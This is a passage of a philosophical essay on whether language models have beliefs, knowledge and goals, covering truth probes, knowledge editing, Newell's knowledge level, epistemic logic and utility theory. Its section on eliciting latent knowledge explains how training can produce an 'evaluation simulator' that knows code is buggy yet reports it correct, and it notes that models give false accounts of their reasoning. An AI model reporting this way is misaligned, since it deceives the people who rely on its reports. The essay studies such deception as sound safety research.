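In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using only a language model's activations. It did very well on their data, but Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" and no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they negated the sentences in a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and training method. Guessing would give about 50% on an even mix of true and false sentences. Training the classifiers on other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

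Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then looked for a direction of truth. A list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the average point for many false sentences from the average for true ones gives a direction, and a sentence's position along it may indicate whether the model takes the sentence to be true. They asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and moved its activations from the true side to the false side, or the reverse. In large enough models, this could make the model treat a true statement as false or a false one as true. But in some cases the direction for ordinary statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones, which counts against uniformity.

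Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this in 2024 by finding two directions, one for truth in general and one that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. The following numbers are invented, but they illustrate how this could cause the earlier failure:

| Sentence | General truth | Polarity-sensitive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
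| Lyon is the capital of France (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Lyon is not the capital of France (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Training a probe on only the first two sentences does not separate the two directions, because they agree on both. A probe that uses the sum of the two directions does no better than chance on the negated sentences. A probe that uses the polarity-sensitive direction misclassifies both negated sentences, so it scores 50% overall. Only the general direction classifies all four sentences correctly.

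In this example, the polarity-sensitive number shows whether the sentence would be true without the word "not". A network could use that to process a negated sentence, much as a person has to consider whether Lyon is the capital before judging that it is not. Bürger and colleagues found that the general direction also worked on topics the probe had not been trained on, so the network does seem to have something closer to a uniform mark of truth. But adding negations rules out only one of the rival explanations, and the general direction could still track what most people believe.

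### Whether these states drive behaviour

Experiments on truth directions mostly check whether a model changes its verdict on a sentence. A belief should also affect how the believer answers related questions. In a 2022 experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", which stopped the model from producing "Paris", and then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last layer before the output, restoring activations in a middle layer had the most effect. Researchers can then retrain that layer so that the model produces "Rome" instead.

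A model with this implanted fact will also advise someone who wants to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. This is better evidence of belief than a single changed answer, because nobody trained it to give that advice. But the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could name the tower when given the city, as well as the city when given the tower. Chalmers also reports that the method treated "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, as though it had changed how the model handles certain words rather than what it takes to be true.

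In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and their colleagues traced longer chains of causes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was in public use at the time. They found that it answered some factual questions by combining separately stored facts. It also used the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate machinery to express the result in each language. A belief about cheese should not depend on the language of the question, so these features are better candidates for components of belief than the ones in the edited model. However, Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede point out in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* that the researchers traced a simplified replacement for the original network. The findings hold for Claude only as far as the replacement works the same way.

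Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when two answers compete. They asked Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions that the models could answer correctly. A prompt might cite an encyclopedia as saying that the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital. Other prompts attributed the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post, or told the model to trust its own knowledge or to treat the user as authoritative. The model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

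To measure how strongly each answer was present, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took the activations at every layer for every token of the reasoning. They inserted each set into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. The "belief dominance" of an answer $b$ over a stretch of reasoning $g$ is

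$$\text{BD}(g,b)=\frac{1}{|g|\cdot L}\sum_i\sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell,b)$$

where $|g|$ is the number of tokens, $L$ is the number of layers, $h_i^\ell$ is the set of activations for token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\psi$ is 1 if any of several attempts to decode those activations mentions $b$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model with 80 layers writes 100 tokens, which gives 8,000 sets of activations. If "Paris" comes out of 1,200 of them and "New York" out of 400, their dominance scores are 0.15 and 0.05, and Paris leads by 0.10.

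The lead predicted the model's final answer. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues amplified the activations for one of the answers, the model gave that answer between 66.7% and 85.4% of the time. This is causal evidence that a probe alone cannot provide. It is less clear that these states are beliefs, because the measure detects the concept of Paris, not the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. A model that writes "the user is wrong about New York" will also have New York in its activations. Averaging over the whole reasoning reduces this problem, but a long rebuttal could still raise the score of the answer it rejects.

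Amplifying "New York" could also make the model more likely to write those words without changing its view of France. When researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the model kept bringing up the bridge. A stronger test, like the advice to fly to Rome, would be whether the steered model also tells a traveller to go to New York to visit the French parliament. That would be harder to explain as a preference for certain words.

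### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers wants researchers to go beyond isolated facts and work out which propositional attitudes a system has, a project he calls propositional interpretability. Its most ambitious goal is "thought logging", a method that would use facts about a system's computation to produce a running list of its attitudes. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then an 80% credence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move.

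The idea goes back to a debate in the 1970s about how to interpret a stranger from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour, while Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person. Lewis knew that his version was impossible in practice, since nobody has all the facts about a brain. Researchers have nearly all the relevant facts about an AI system's computation, but they lack a complete theory of content that would take them from those facts to beliefs and desires. A full log of a system's attitudes would also be impossibly long, because someone who believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgments, or only the most important attitudes.

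Probes can find only the propositions that researchers thought to look for, and to train one, researchers need to know which propositions are true. Sparse auto-encoders avoid the first problem. These are networks that redescribe a model's activations using a very large number of units, few of which are active at once. The one that Anthropic used on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time, and just under half seemed to be interpretable. But the units mostly stand for concepts rather than propositions. A text in which Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Japan activates the same concepts as one in which they live in each other's countries, although the two texts state different propositions.

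Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on this in 2024 by training one probe to find names and another to find countries. Activations for things that belong together share values in a particular part of the space, so the researchers could match names to countries and recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. The method works only for simple, prearranged kinds of fact. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2026) took a more open-ended approach by training language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. These models can give answers that nobody anticipated, but researchers then need a way to check them.

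A model's written reasoning is an imperfect log of its beliefs and goals, even when it states goals and probabilities outright. Models sometimes give false accounts of why they reached an answer, and the written steps probably leave out much of what affects it. Chalmers also notes that most methods have been developed for something like belief. It is not obvious how to extend these methods to goals, or how to tell a belief from something the model is only supposing.

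Another difficulty arises if content depends on a system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its seas is a different chemical, XYZ. People there think about XYZ when people here think about water, even if everything inside their heads is the same. The contents of two identical networks could differ in the same way, so no log based only on their activations would be complete. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment, or recording a narrower content such as "the clear liquid around here", which would usually explain behaviour just as well.

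Some critics would say that a full description of the algorithm makes it unnecessary to attribute attitudes to the system. Chalmers accepts that the algorithm may predict a system's behaviour better than its attitudes do, but he thinks an explanation that mentions only the algorithm would be too complicated for people to follow and would miss general patterns. Dennett also made the point about missing patterns with his example of the Martians and the stockbroker. Chalmers also does not assume that a system with attitudes must contain sentences in a language of thought.

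### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Cappelen and Dever argue that finding an internal representation with these methods is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a model has a mental state. Their argument against necessity begins with the complex grammatical rules that linguists use to explain how people build sentences, which ordinary speakers cannot state. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone whose brain has a "Chomsky module" that applies these rules, but who normally speaks by adapting remembered sentences with rough shortcuts. The module occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. A scientist who scans this person's brain while they talk will find only the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever hold that the speaker is still following the rules, because the module corrects the shortcuts to fit them.

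They then imagine the module outside the speaker's head. A linguist who corrected the speaker could do the module's job, as could a community whose shared practice follows the rules. So if Claude infers "if A, then D" from "if A, then B", "if B, then C" and "if C, then D", it may have reasoned through the intermediate steps even if researchers can find no trace of them in the network.

A representationalist can accept much of this. Fodor allowed that a system can follow a rule without representing it. The example works best for rules that a speaker has learned over a long time. But if a user tells a model that the bridge closed this morning, past corrections alone cannot make it true that the model now believes this. The news must have changed something in the conversation or the activations. That change might be too complicated for any existing probe to detect, so a failed search is only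 weak evidence that the model lacks the belief.

Cappelen and Dever argue against sufficiency using the example of a network that identifies animals. Researchers construct the image that most strongly activates one part of the network, see what looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that this part detects snouts. But the image is just an arrangement of pixels that the researchers interpreted as a snout. Cappelen and Dever compare this to discovering that the neurons active when someone thinks about Aristotle form the shape of Argentina, which would not mean the person was thinking about Argentina.

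This is a good reason not to read content directly off a picture or a label. It is much less of a problem for the Othello experiment, where the claim that a state represents a tile rests on what the state correlates with and how changing it affects the moves. Cappelen and Dever themselves say that resemblance or reliable causation might give an image its content, and that findings of this kind could support conclusions about thought when combined with further philosophical argument. The theories of content are attempts to supply that argument. A critic can reject all of them, but would then need another account of what gives brain states their content.

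### Belief or mere acceptance

Friedman and Duede raise a different problem in their draft of May 2026. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding what to do. An engineer may design a bridge as though every lane will always be full of lorries, without believing this. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, so the same engineer may assume light traffic when planning the drive home. Beliefs respond to evidence and are supposed to stay the same across contexts.

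A state of acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. It would affect what the model writes, could concern any subject, would have to be reasonably coherent, and would be accurate if the accepted propositions were mostly true. Friedman and Duede conclude that existing probes cannot distinguish belief from mere acceptance, and that researchers should start with how models behave across many kinds of conversation.

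They support this with an example from biology. Certain fish produce electric fields and adjust them to avoid interfering with one another. Scientists mapped this response by applying signals to a fish's whole body. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

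The objection applies to the experiment on competing answers. A model told to treat the user as authoritative may only be going along with the user when it says the capital of France is New York. The design also suggests how to separate belief from acceptance, because an encyclopedia's claim is evidence, whereas an instruction to defer to the user is a practical reason. If the internal measure moved towards New York as much after the instruction as after the encyclopedia's claim, it would be tracking what the model accepts. If the instruction changed the final answer but not the measure, the measure would be a better candidate for belief.

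Friedman and Duede say that designing data to separate belief from acceptance would be a research project of its own. They add that if beliefs can be stored in fragments, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think, a real belief might vary with context, as acceptance does. Researchers would therefore need to change the stakes and the evidence separately. Suppose a delivery agent has read one report that a bridge is open. It takes the bridge when a mistake would delay it by a minute, but takes the detour when a mistake would delay it by a day. Researchers could not tell from its route alone whether it had become less confident or more cautious. If a mark of truth had already passed the other tests, they could check whether it was equally strong in both cases.

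## Knowledge ascribed from outside the system

The owner of a delivery agent may say that it knows the bridge is open, even if the owner has no idea what goes on inside it. Some AI researchers and computer scientists have defined knowledge so that the owner's statement can be true even if nothing in the agent represents the bridge as open. One of their definitions depends on how the agent acts, and another on how its internal state varies with its surroundings.

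### Newell's knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Allen Newell observed that AI researchers had a fairly precise notion of a representation as a data structure together with the operations that read and change it. But they used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever a representation contained, and Newell wanted to define it separately.

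Newell started from the fact that engineers can describe the same computer as circuits carrying voltages, as logic operating on bits, or as a program operating on symbols. A programmer can work without knowing about the circuits, although they explain how the program runs. Newell added a level above the program, at which the system is an agent with only goals, knowledge and a body that can act. The agent obeys one law, which he called the principle of rationality: if it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever one has to ascribe to the agent for this law to predict its behaviour.

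Suppose a user asks a programming agent to change a setting, and the agent goes straight to the backup folder. Assuming its goal is to change the setting, this choice is rational if it knows that the configuration file is there, so an observer should ascribe that knowledge to it.

Newell's knowledge level is very close to Dennett's intentional stance, as Newell acknowledged. He read Dennett as saying that a stance belongs to the observer, whereas Newell thought the knowledge level was as real as the circuits. Like Dennett, Newell was mainly describing belief. He followed the AI practice of using "knowledge" even for information that might be wrong, so on his definition an agent can "know" that a file is in the backup folder when it isn't.

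Newell argued that no data structure could itself be the knowledge. A chess program may store a position as a short list of pieces and squares. From this list it can work out whether the queen can take a pawn, whether the capture would be possible if the bishop moved or the rook were gone, and so on without end. No finite list contains all these facts. The program derives them by running processes on the stored position, and which facts it will need depends on the game.

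He summed this up in the slogan "Representation = Knowledge + Access". One of the puzzles he mentions shows how much access matters. The task is to cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares, using 31 dominoes. A program that represents the task as a search through arrangements of dominoes has an enormous number to check. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and each domino must cover one of each. A program that represents the board by these two numbers can immediately determine that the task is impossible. The first program's representation also determines the answer, but finding it takes much more computation.

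Newell held that an agent must contain a symbol system that lets it act as if it had the knowledge, so he did not think the inside of a system was irrelevant. He also thought that descriptions in terms of knowledge and goals often fail to predict behaviour. His example is a story by Frank Stockton in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he would have to marry. The princess knows which is which and signals to him which door to open. Even someone who knew what she knew and what she wanted could not predict which door she chose, because she wants him to live but does not want to lose him to a rival.

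### Sentences in the machine

Other AI researchers expected a machine's knowledge to be explicitly represented inside it. Brian Cantwell Smith, whose dissertation, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), was about programs that reason about their own reasoning, formulated this assumption as the "knowledge representation hypothesis". According to one of the two versions that Rapaport (2004) quotes in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, anything that can reason intelligently about the world must contain structures "of a roughly linguistic sort" that represent what it knows and believes. It must also contain a process that responds only to the form of these structures. Fodor made much the same claim about people.

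The other version requires that outside observers naturally read the structures as a statement of what the system knows, and that the structures help cause the behaviour that shows this knowledge, whether or not anyone reads them that way. Newell could accept something like the second requirement. When his colleagues said that a program had proved a theorem because it knew the distributive law, he took them to mean that some structure in the program held the law and had helped select a step in the proof. But he thought that pictures, models and remembered scenes could hold knowledge, just as sentences could, and he didn't expect a separate structure for each thing known.

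In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) described the prevailing view, which defined a machine as knowing a fact if its state encodes a sentence expressing it, or if the machine's logical rules can derive such a sentence from others it encodes. He considered this conception of knowledge very limited, and contrasted it with one based on the relation between a machine's state and its environment.

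### The robot in the corridor

Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi use a definition of this second kind in their 1995 textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*. A situation, in this definition, includes both the system and its surroundings. Let $S$ be the set of possible situations, and let $r(s)$ be the system's internal state in situation $s$. Then

$$K\varphi \text{ is true in } s \iff \varphi \text{ is true in every } s' \in S \text{ with } r(s')=r(s)$$

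A system knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true in every possible situation in which its internal state is the same as it is now.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with 20 numbered positions, and its position sensor errs by at most one. If the sensor reads 7, the robot is at 6, 7 or 8. The robot knows that its position is at least 5, because that is true in all three cases. It doesn't know that its position is 7, even if it is, because the same reading could occur at 6 or 8.

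The robot could be very simple, with a sensor voltage that goes directly to the motor and slows it towards the end of the corridor. The robot would then contain no sentences, no symbol for "position" and nothing that corresponds to the number 5. It does need an internal state, because it has to be in a different state at position 2, but that state does not have to represent what the robot knows. If there is a fire door at position 4 and carpet from position 6 on, then with the same voltage the robot also knows that it is past the door and on carpet. Someone might reasonably say that the voltage represents the robot's position, but it would be odd to say that it represents carpet.

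This definition is nearly the same as Dretske's condition for a state to carry information. Dretske required more for representation and still more for belief, but under this definition carrying the information is enough for knowledge. It therefore implies that a thermostat with a reliable sensor knows that the room is cold.

The robot's knowledge also depends on what it remembers. Suppose it reads 7 and then moves forward exactly one position, so that it must now be at 7, 8 or 9. The sensor then reads 9, which on its own is consistent with positions 8, 9 and 10. A robot whose state still depends on both readings knows that it is at 8 or 9, while a robot that keeps only the latest reading cannot rule out 10.

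The first robot knows this even if it stores the old reading in a register that never affects the motor. On Newell's definition, an unused register would give the robot no knowledge, because we can predict what it does without mentioning the old reading. The two definitions also disagree about mistakes. If a robot at position 2 acts as though it were past the fire door, it has false "knowledge" in Newell's sense. On the other definition it cannot know a falsehood, because the actual situation is one of those in which $\varphi$ has to be true.

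Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Probable Epistemic Properties*, point out that knowledge defined in this way obeys S5, a standard logic of knowledge, although the machine need not store any formulas. In S5, a system that knows something also knows that it knows it, and a system that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. Both properties follow trivially from the definition and don't require self-awareness. Whether the robot knows that it is at 7 depends only on its internal state, so the answer is the same in every situation that shares that state.

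The definition has practical uses. An overview of their work, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, describes how engineers can specify an agent in a logic of knowledge and have a program turn it into a machine that contains no symbolic expressions and always responds within a fixed time. Network designers use the definition to work out what each computer can rely on. If a network sometimes loses messages, a computer that has just sent one is in the same state whether or not the message arrived, so the computer doesn't know that it arrived. It does know once it receives an acknowledgement, but the computer that sent the acknowledgement doesn't know whether that arrived.

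### Knowing everything that follows

If a statement is true in every situation that matches the robot's state, so is everything that follows from it. The robot in the corridor therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows. It also knows every theorem of mathematics, since theorems are true in all situations. Logicians call this logical omniscience.

The definition looks wrong in cases that matter. Under it, a computer that receives the number 8,051 immediately knows the factors, because the number is $83\times97$ in every situation in which the computer has stored it. But some widely used encryption is secure only because a computer can have a very large number without being able to find its factors. The definition cannot distinguish having a number from knowing its factors.

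Newell accepted a similar consequence, since he ascribes to an agent everything that one can infer from the logical statements it has. He replied that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It is good for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of figures, but bad for predicting what they will know after a few minutes with a new set of axioms. He admitted that one could use this reply to dodge any objection, but he thought that theories of the symbol level could make up for what the approximation leaves out by explaining how agents arrive at their actions. People already correct for the approximation when they allow that others forget things or haven't had time to think. Newell's reply is a reasonable defence of the approximation as a tool, but it implies that whether someone really knows a distant consequence depends on how they process information.

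Network designers can reply that they only want to know what information is available to each machine. Used this way, the definition is most informative about what a system does not know. If the robot's state is the same at positions 6, 7 and 8, no change to its program will let it tell from that state alone whether it has reached 7. It needs a better sensor or more memory. Saying that a computer knows the factors of 8,051 is much less informative, since it means only that the information is available to a program that could extract it.

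A definition of knowledge can also require that the system be able to compute the answer. Halpern, Moses and Vardi called this algorithmic knowledge in the 1990s. A program that tries 2 and then each odd number in turn will find that 83 divides 8,051 on its 42nd attempt, so it can count as knowing the factors if it has time for 42 divisions. With a number hundreds of digits long, the same program might not finish in any practical time. Knowledge then depends on the system's internal procedures as well as its state, but it still doesn't require a stored sentence about the factors.

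### Which situations are possible

What the robot knows also depends on which situations the designer counts as possible. If the designer includes those in which the sensor has jammed at 7, the robot could be anywhere in the corridor, and it no longer knows that its position is at least 5. If the robot always stops at even-numbered positions and the designer excludes the odd ones, the robot knows from a reading of 7 that it is at 6 or 8. The robot's state and actual position could be the same in each case, but the designer would ascribe different knowledge to it.

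The choice depends on assumptions that can be false, so it isn't arbitrary. Suppose a designer assumes that the sensor errs by at most one position, and says that a reading of 7 lets the robot know it is at 5 or beyond. If the sensor sometimes errs by three positions, the robot could be at 4, and the designer is wrong. People also ignore remote possibilities when they ascribe knowledge in everyday life. They say they know where their parked car is, although a thief might have moved it.

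A designer who doesn't want to rule out jammed sensors altogether can say that the robot knows anything at least 99% probable given its state. This definition also weakens logical omniscience. If a robot has 100 independent readings and each is 99% likely to be right, it knows each fact, but the chance that all of them are true is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so it doesn't know their conjunction. The designer still has to decide where the probabilities come from.

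The possible situations are much harder to specify for a language model. A model's weights depend on its training text, so one could say that the model knows Canberra is the capital of Australia if this is true in every possible situation that would have produced those weights. But that requires ruling out situations in which the text was wrong. By this definition, a hard disk containing the same text would also know at least as much as the model. Newell can avoid this result because a disk has no goals and selects no actions.

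### Getting a model to report what it knows

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, however training has shaped it internally. The knowledge is latent because it concerns things hidden from the people asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a drone that sends its laser measurements to a human operator. The drone can use the measurements to judge the shape and distance of an object ahead, but the operator cannot interpret them, despite having all the drone's data.

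The knowledge one would have to elicit from a model depends on what knowledge is. Suppose a model reviews a program with a subtle bug and says that the program works. If knowledge is just information in the model's state, any model with the whole program in its input knows about the bug, because the program's text determines whether it has the bug. The model would also know the factors of every number it reads. No training could get it to report all this, and failing to do so would not be dishonest.

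If knowledge consists of stored sentences, researchers must find the sentence about the bug and translate it, perhaps with something like a truth probe. If the model has stored no such sentence and cannot derive one, it has nothing to report. On Newell's definition, researchers should look at what else the model does. They have a reason to ascribe the knowledge if the model says that the program works but avoids running the faulty part, or if it fixes the bug when asked to improve the program, but not if nothing it does depends on the bug.

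The 2026 paper uses a definition between these. It represents a system's beliefs as a causal model, which specifies how things in its environment affect one another and how probable their values are. An answer is honest if no other answer is more probable under this model, given what the system observes. A false answer can therefore be honest, as in the MASK benchmark, and so can an answer that the system thinks is probably wrong. If the system gives sun a probability of 40% and rain and fog 30% each, "sunny" is the honest answer, because the paper deals with best guesses and not reports of confidence.

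The paper doesn't say that the causal model must be an identifiable part of the system. It describes very capable systems as representing the world "either implicitly or explicitly", and it defines an agent by the policy it follows in each set of circumstances, which assumes nothing about the agent's internal structure. The link between behaviour and belief comes from a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every change to its environment must have a nearly accurate causal model of that environment. No existing system does that well, so the theorem does not show that a given language model has a definite set of beliefs. The paper also assumes that agents make the best possible use of their models, which brings back a form of logical omniscience.

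### What the impossibility theorem proves

The first result is that if a system is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers might therefore train such a system to be honest, but developers can reward only the answers that they, or whatever they use to evaluate it, judge to be true.

Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty, and the developers reward a model for matching the labels. One model might give its own best guess, while another predicts the engineer's label. The paper calls the second an evaluation simulator. If the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of bug, and 30 of the programs have it, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while an honest model that is always right matches only 970. The paper proves that when the evaluator makes predictable mistakes, every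 system that does as well as possible in training is a simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because a system can't learn to predict them.

The impossibility theorem covers the case where the engineer labels all 1,000 programs correctly. Both models then get a perfect training score, so the developers cannot use the scores to tell which model they have. If someone later gives the models a program with a bug that the engineer would miss, the honest model classifies it as faulty and the simulator classifies it as correct.

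The theorem assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data, which is almost certainly true of any human evaluator. It also assumes, roughly, that for all the developers know, the training method might produce any of the systems that do as well as possible in training. The simulator is one of those systems, so the conclusion follows quickly. The abstract makes the result sound as though it covers every method that relies on feedback about behaviour. But real training methods favour some networks over others that score equally well, and the theorem does not apply if developers know that their method favours honest ones. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce a simulator, or which kind of system real methods favour.

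The paper assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so it leaves open what an honest answer would be when nothing in the system's model corresponds to the question. The first two results also assume that the system's answers don't affect what they describe. This assumption fits a weather reporter better than a code reviewer whose approval determines whether anyone fixes a bug.

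The simulator in the proof has an accurate model of the world, so it believes that the program is faulty and says otherwise. But a real system might learn only how engineers judge programs. If the engineer cannot detect the bug, the bug does not affect such a system's answers, and Newell's definition gives no reason to say that the system knows about it. The system would be giving wrong answers without hiding anything. A representationalist could still ask whether some internal state marks the program as faulty.

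The paper offers no solution, but suggests using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals, to provide feedback so that training no longer depends on the answers alone. For this to work, researchers would need to find a state that represents whether a program is correct and distinguish it from one that represents what the engineer will say. The 1,000 labelled programs could not distinguish the two, just as sentences that are both true and widely believed cannot show which property a probe detects.

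## Goals as descriptions and goals as internal states

Users who say that a programming agent wants the tests to pass may not know whether anything inside it represents that goal. Economists similarly describe people as maximising utility, a number that measures how much someone wants an outcome, but disagree about whether the number stands for anything in a person's mind.

### What a representation theorem proves

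In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. Their theorem is about gambles with known probabilities. For a delivery agent, the conditions are roughly these:

- It can compare any two gambles.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both gambles, and likewise for other percentages.
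- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

If the agent meets these conditions, one can give every outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Let delivering today be worth 1 and never delivering be worth 0. If the agent is indifferent between delivering tomorrow for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of today and a 30% chance of never, then tomorrow is worth 0.7. The theorem guarantees that numbers found this way also fit the agent's other preferences. For example, the agent will prefer tomorrow for certain to a 60% chance of today and a 40% chance of never.

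In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a stronger theorem, which does not take the probabilities as given. If an agent's preferences among actions are coherent enough, they determine both a utility for each outcome and a probability for each situation the agent might be in. Wilder points out that we can then call those probabilities the agent's beliefs. Savage had to assume that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every situation. This assumption rules out the odd interpretation of the delivery robot at the bridge, but the robot's choices could not show that the assumption is true of the robot.

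Both theorems start with preferences and show that some function fits them. They don't show that the agent stores the number 0.7 or calculates any averages.

### Whether the utility is real

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts two interpretations of utilities and degrees of belief. Philosophers usually adopt the mentalistic interpretation, which treats them as psychologically real. Economists usually adopt the behaviouristic one, which treats them as merely representing an agent's preferences. Okasha argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing what agents do, but that a theory of how they ought to choose still needs the behaviouristic one.

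Mentalism might be the better view for describing agents, because if "tomorrow is worth 0.7" only summarises an agent's choices, it can't explain them. Advice is different because if utility were a real quantity, such as strength of desire, someone could ask why they should maximise its average instead of playing safe. If utility only summarises coherent preferences, advising people to maximise expected utility is just advising them to be coherent.

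In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". They held that only people's choices are evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories that predict the same choices are equivalent. They thus treated utility as an intervening variable. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that sciences often acquire new kinds of evidence, and that a theory's claims can go beyond its evidence, as when archaeologists use the pots they dig up to support theories about how people lived. Both replies are stronger for AI systems, because researchers can already read a network's activations as well as observe its choices.

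Dietrich and List also reject the idea that economists should explain choices by brain processes instead of preferences. They treat a preference as a real psychological state, which counts as a preference because it plays the right role in explaining action. So their mentalism is closer to Lewis's view than to Fodor's, and it doesn't require any neuron or activation to store a number such as 0.7. *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* (Thoma, 2021) argues that even people who want decision theory to provide everyday psychological explanations should interpret its preferences behaviourally. Someone who accepts this can still think agents have desires, but shouldn't expect to infer those desires directly from a utility function.

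### A utility function for anything

If all it takes to have a goal is to behave as if one were maximising some utility function, everything has a goal. Let $\pi(h_t)$ be what a system does at step $t$, given everything that has happened so far, and define

$$U(a_1,a_2,\dots)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_t=\pi(h_t)\text{ at every step}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Any system perfectly maximises a utility function $U$ that gives a score of 1 to whatever the system does. This is true even of a rock rolling down a hill. If a system acts at random, one can wait until it has finished and then give a score of 1 to what it did. Such a function does not help anyone predict the system, because they would have to know what the system was going to do before they could write the function down.

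Requiring coherent preferences doesn't solve the problem. A robot that drives from dock 1 to dock 2, then to dock 3, then back to dock 1, using up its battery on the way, seems to have circular preferences. But the robot is coherent if it wants to drive in circles. Whether its preferences are coherent depends on which features of the outcomes we allow them to be based on.

Wilder points out that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. A useful definition of a goal must therefore restrict what the goal can be or require more than the behaviour already observed. Smolin and Wilder's hidden-number test of belief needed a restriction for the same reason.

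### Three tests that a system can fail

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row. There is cheese in the left or right square, and the mouse can smell which. Each trial ends after one step. Over 20 trials, the cheese is on each side ten times. One mouse always steps towards the cheese, and another always steps right.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, would compare two explanations of each mouse. A *device* is a system described by how it responds to each input, and an *agent* is a system described by what it is trying to achieve. If an observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

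$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}$$

On the device hypothesis, the mouse has some fixed tendency to go left when it smells cheese on the left, and a separate tendency for the other smell. If the observer knows nothing about these tendencies, the chance of the mouse responding the same way 10 times running is 1/11 for each smell, or 1/121 for both. On the agent hypothesis, the mouse wants the cheese and does the best thing with some unknown reliability, and the chance of it doing so 20 times running is 1/21. The observer should therefore be 85% confident that a mouse that follows the cheese is an agent. The agent hypothesis does better because a single goal accounts for both responses.

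The mouse that always steps right finds the cheese only half the time, and by the same calculation it is almost certainly a device. But if the observer had considered the goal of being on the right instead of getting cheese, the probability that this mouse is an agent would have been 85%. Adding the equally simple device "always step right" would lower this to about 50%. So the result depends on which goals and devices the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this, since they think of agency as relative to an observer. They also suggest giving less weight to goals and devices that take a longer program to describe.

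They tried their method on an object moving around a grid with walls and coloured balloons. The method strongly favoured the device hypothesis when the object ran in circles or followed the walls. When the object went straight to a balloon, the method favoured the agent hypothesis by about 900 to 1. It also favoured the agent hypothesis when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all was good evidence of a goal.

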